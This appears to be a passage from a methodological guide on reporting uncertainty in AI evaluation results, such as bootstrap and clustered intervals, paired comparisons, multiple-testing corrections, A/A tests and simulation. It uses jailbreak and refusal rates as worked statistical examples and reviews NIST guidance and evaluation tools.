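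Anyone reporting a bootstrap interval also needs to state what they resampled, how many times, and with which seed. With 2,000 resamples, some of the intervals in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* changed noticeably with the seed, so the paper used 10,000 for those. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes a signed, machine-readable certificate that records the score, its interval, the method and the bootstrap settings. In its worked example, a system passes if the whole interval clears the required threshold and goes to further review if the threshold lies inside the interval.

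A clear description of the method is useful even when it doesn't suit the claim. *Green Shielding* (2026) explains that its bootstrap treats every pair of question and run as a separate observation. Readers can tell from this, without access to the data, that the intervals may be too narrow for claims about new questions.

### One result, reported twice

Suppose the jailbreak rate in the 12-template example was 38% under the old system prompt and 23% under the new one. A poor report might read:

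> The new system prompt reduced the attack success rate from 38% ± 2.0 to 23% ± 1.7 (p < 0.001). It makes the model robust to jailbreaks.

A good one might read:

> The team inserted 600 harmful requests into 12 jailbreak templates, 50 per template, and ran each prompt once under each system prompt on the same model. The jailbreak rate was 38% under the old system prompt and 23% under the new one, a fall of 15 percentage points. For new templates similar to these, the 95% interval for the fall is 4 to 26 points (CR2 standard error of 4.9 points, clustered by template, 11 degrees of freedom). For new requests in the same templates, the 95% interval is 11 to 19 points. The rate fell by 5 to 40 points on nine templates, stayed the same on two and rose by 20 points on one. The intervals do not account for judge errors. The judge disagreed with human labels on 4 of 100 randomly chosen outputs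 under the old system prompt and 5 of 100 under the new one.

The poor report's arithmetic is correct, but its standard errors (the figures after "±") assume 600 independent outputs, and its p-value comes from a test that ignores both the pairing and the templates. For a claim about new templates, the p-value is 0.011. The report also omits the template on which the new system prompt does harm, even though an attacker may need only that template.

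### Misreading error bars

Many charts draw bars that extend one standard error to either side of a score. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on his blog Stats for Evals, Arawjo warns that readers assume such bars almost certainly contain the true value, when the probability is about 68%. Readers then take a gap between two bars as proof of a difference. But if the bars of two independent rates with equal standard errors just touch, the p-value is about 0.16.

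Readers tend to make the opposite mistake with 95% intervals. Like Luettgau and colleagues, they take any overlap to mean that the difference could be due to chance, but two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is significant.

Overlap is an even worse guide if both arms use the same prompts. Suppose 200 prompts have an average jailbreak rate of 30% without an intervention and 25% with it. The per-prompt rates have a standard deviation of 35 points in each arm and a correlation of 0.9 between arms. The 95% intervals for the two arms run from 25% to 35% and from 20% to 30%, so they overlap by about half. But the 95% interval for the effect runs from −7.2 to −2.8 points, well below zero.

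The remedy is to report an interval for the difference itself. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on Earth data, does this by resampling whole test items and recalculating the average difference. On its measure of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.193 higher than Qwen3.5-35B, with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.214.

An undefined "±" leaves even the width of the interval open. A jailbreak rate of "12% ± 3" could mean any of the following:

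| Meaning of ± 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 9.0% to 15.0% |
| Standard deviation over five training runs | 8.3% to 15.7% |
| One standard error | 6.1% to 17.9% |

One sentence defining "±" is enough to prevent the confusion. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and video, defines its "±" as half the width of a 95% bootstrap interval over test items.

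Readers can sometimes work out what an undefined "±" means. In the poor report, $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62/600}$ is 2.0 percentage points, so the "±" must be one textbook standard error. If a paper gives only a standard error for each arm and the arms share prompts, the standard error of the effect must lie between the difference of those two standard errors and their sum. When prompts that are dangerous in one arm tend to be dangerous in the other, the standard error of the effect is at most the square root of the sum of their squares. In the earlier example with 100 prompts run ten times per arm, the standard errors of the two rates are 2.8 and 1.2 points, so the standard error of the effect is between 1.6 and 3.1 points. The correct value is 2.6.

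Arawjo also objects to drawing error bars on bar charts at all. Experiments by the visualisation researchers Correll and Gleicher suggest that viewers consider values inside the coloured bar more likely than values above it, and treat values beyond the end of an error bar as impossible. Arawjo instead proposes a band that is solid over the 95% interval and fades out towards the limits of the 99.9% interval.

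### Choosing the smallest standard error afterwards

An analyst who calculates several standard errors may be tempted to report the smallest. With the same multiplier, its interval lies inside all the others, so it covers the truth no more often than the worst of them. Even if outcomes in the 12 templates were unrelated, so that clustering made no difference in theory, the clustered standard error would be smaller than the ordinary one more than half the time, because an estimate from 12 groups varies a lot. Analysts can avoid the problem by writing down the estimator and the level of clustering before they see the results. If they try alternatives later, they should report all of them.

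### Testing many categories

If an intervention has no effect and a team tests ten independent categories of harm at the 5% level, the team has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result. With 20 categories, the chance is 64%.

Suppose the five smallest p-values from ten categories are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.031, and the other five exceed 0.05. The common corrections give different results:

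| Correction | Rule | Significant categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | p at most 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | p at most 0.05/10 | 1 |
| Holm | Smallest p at most 0.05/10, next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ whose $k$th smallest p is at most $0.05k/10$ | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the categories are related. Holm finds at least as many effects, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, if the tests are independent or positively related. It suits a team that wants a list of categories to investigate. Holm is the better choice for a public claim that a filter makes a model refuse harmless medical questions.

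Another mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between categories because it is significant in only one of them. Suppose the jailbreak rate falls by 10 points for fraud and by 6 points for weapons, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first fall is significant. But the difference between the two falls is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which gives a p-value of 0.48.

A single test can show whether effects vary across $m$ independent categories. The analyst calculates

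$$Q = \sum_k \frac{(\hat\tau_k - \bar\tau)^2}{\mathrm{SE}_k^2},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average effect, weighted by $1/\mathrm{SE}_k^2$, and compares $Q$ with a chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. For the 12 templates, $Q$ is $3200/50$, or 64. If the effect were the same on every template, $Q$ would exceed 31 only about once in a thousand studies. After subtracting the noise, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 16 points, which tells readers more than a list of 12 p-values.

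### Splitting the control arm against itself

Two checks work even for someone who does not follow the derivation of a standard error. The first, known as an A/A test, compares the control arm with itself, so that every significant difference is a false positive:

1. Take only the control outputs, all from the same version of the system.
2. Split the units of assignment at random into two pretend arms, in the same proportions and within the same strata as in the real study.
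3. Run the planned analysis and record whether the difference is significant at the 5% level.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the significant differences.

A sound analysis should produce about 50. Anything between 36 and 64 is compatible with chance.

Suppose a company has 500 control users with 40 messages each, a refusal rate of about 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.2. It randomly divides these users into two pretend arms 1,000 times and tests for a difference at the 5% level each time. An analysis that treats the messages as independent would find a significant difference in about 510 of the 1,000 splits. Clustering by user should reduce this to about 50. The check needs to assign users to arms, as the real study did, because assigning individual messages would spread each user over both arms and the analysis that ignores clustering would pass the check.

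Passing an A/A test is necessary but not sufficient for a standard error to be correct, because the intervention has no effect in the test. Both pretend arms have the same variance, so the test cannot detect the error from pooling the variances when the real arms have different jailbreak rates and sizes. It also cannot detect that a standard error ignores variation in the effect between prompts or templates. If every prompt ran in both arms, for example, the analyst can run an A/A test by splitting each prompt's control outputs into two halves and analysing the differences. A random-intercept model could pass this test and still give a standard error that is far too small for the effect on new prompts.

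The test also needs enough units, since five control training runs allow only ten splits into groups of two and three. On a live system, a company can run an A/A test with new data by assigning two groups of users to the same version. This also exposes faults in the assignment or the logging.

### Simulating the study

A simulation can include the heterogeneous effects that an A/A test leaves out. The analyst invents a world in which the true effect is known, generates many studies from it and counts how often the interval contains the truth:

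1. Copy the structure of the study, including the numbers of templates, prompts, outputs and training runs.
2. Choose a true average effect, and choose how much effects and jailbreak rates vary between templates, prompts and runs. A pilot study can supply rough values, after a correction for noise.
3. Generate one study. Draw new values for everything that the target treats as a sample, and keep everything else fixed.
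4. Run the planned analysis, with the same code that will analyse the real data.
5. Record whether the 95% interval contains the true effect for the target.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 2,000 times, which measures a coverage of 95% to within about one point.

For the 12 templates, a short calculation gives the coverage that such a simulation should find if template effects are roughly normal:

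| Analysis | New templates in every study | The same 12 templates in every study |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within templates, multiplier 1.96 | 58% | 95% |
| CR0 clustered by template, multiplier 1.96 | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| CR2 clustered by template, 11 degrees of freedom | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The two columns differ only in whether step 3 draws new templates, so the analyst cannot write the simulation without deciding on the target.

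The result depends on the assumptions used to simulate the data, as it did in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations. An analyst should therefore also try less convenient cases, such as an intervention that works very well on two templates and not at all on the other ten. When the true effect is not zero, the share of intervals that exclude zero is the study's power, so the same code can help choose the number of templates before anyone collects data.

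### Official guidance

NIST's draft guideline AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft focuses on capabilities, though NIST says many of the practices also apply to other model properties.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers, according to a news report by Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, says the draft distinguishes between variation due to the random sampling of outputs and variation due to the hypothetical sampling of test items. According to the comment, the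 draft also warns that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, and suggests publishing results for each item as well as averages.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report how much the results for each task vary between runs. Two models with the same score can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably, and developers can more easily fix consistent failures. Publishing the label of every output, with identifiers for its prompt, template, arm and training run, would let readers see this variation and calculate a different standard error. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* had to use simple Wilson intervals for two of its results because it lacked the individual outputs.

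NIST does not seem to have finalised the guideline. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by an international network of government AI institutes, still links to the initial draft, and NIST's page for the centre responsible, now called CAISSI, lists no final version. *Best Practice* excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so teams that compare refusal rates have to adapt advice written for capability scores.

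### What evaluation software calculates

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, reports an average score and its standard error for most kinds of scoring. According to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*, it first averages repeated outputs for the same prompt. The default standard error therefore suits one arm's rate on new, unrelated prompts.

Users have to ask for anything else, such as clustering by a named variable, an interval based on the t-distribution, or a Wilson interval. The Wilson interval uses an effective sample size if they also cluster. With clustering, the t-interval uses the number of clusters minus one as its degrees of freedom, which is too many if one template supplies most of the prompts. If users switch off the averaging over repeated outputs, most metrics receive every output as a separate observation.

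Inspect's documentation lists no metric for the difference between two runs, and even suggests using confidence intervals to decide whether two models' results overlap. Anyone comparing two system prompts therefore has to export the scores for each prompt and calculate the paired differences separately.

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, some scoring functions label a detected refusal as "no answer", which counts as zero. The default averaging then removes the label, so a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer. To measure a refusal rate, a team needs a scoring function that records refusals as the outcome.

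lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics* describes a similar procedure in another widely used tool, which reduces repeated outputs to one score per item before averaging over items. Users can choose the mean, a majority vote or simply the first output. These choices can change the target, so a report should state which one the team used.

### What published results show

Many reports contain no measure of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI systems for hiring and found that 21 of 28 sets of results included only point estimates. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench and GAIA, that reported results without confidence intervals or significance tests, and attributes the omission to the cost of running agents. *FlyAOC* reports intervals from resampling its test items, which requires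 no further runs, but warns that these intervals do not measure how much results would vary if the agents ran again.

Arawjo looked at error bars that AI developers and evaluators had published with capability scores:

| Organisation | What the error bars show |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Standard errors, for a mathematics system |
| Anthropic | "Bootstrap sampling within problems", with no statement of whether the bars are standard errors or intervals |
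| Scale AI | An unlabelled "±", called a "range" on the full leaderboard |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled as such in only two views of the data |
| METR | 95% confidence intervals, labelled |

Anthropic's label suggests that the bars measure variation between attempts at the same problems. If so, they would suit a claim about a fixed benchmark but be too narrow for a claim about new problems, whether they are standard errors or intervals. Anthropic's own 2024 guidance goes further, recommending that anyone comparing models report the average difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. Developers who publish refusal or jailbreak rates for two versions of a model in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, could report the same statistics for each comparison.
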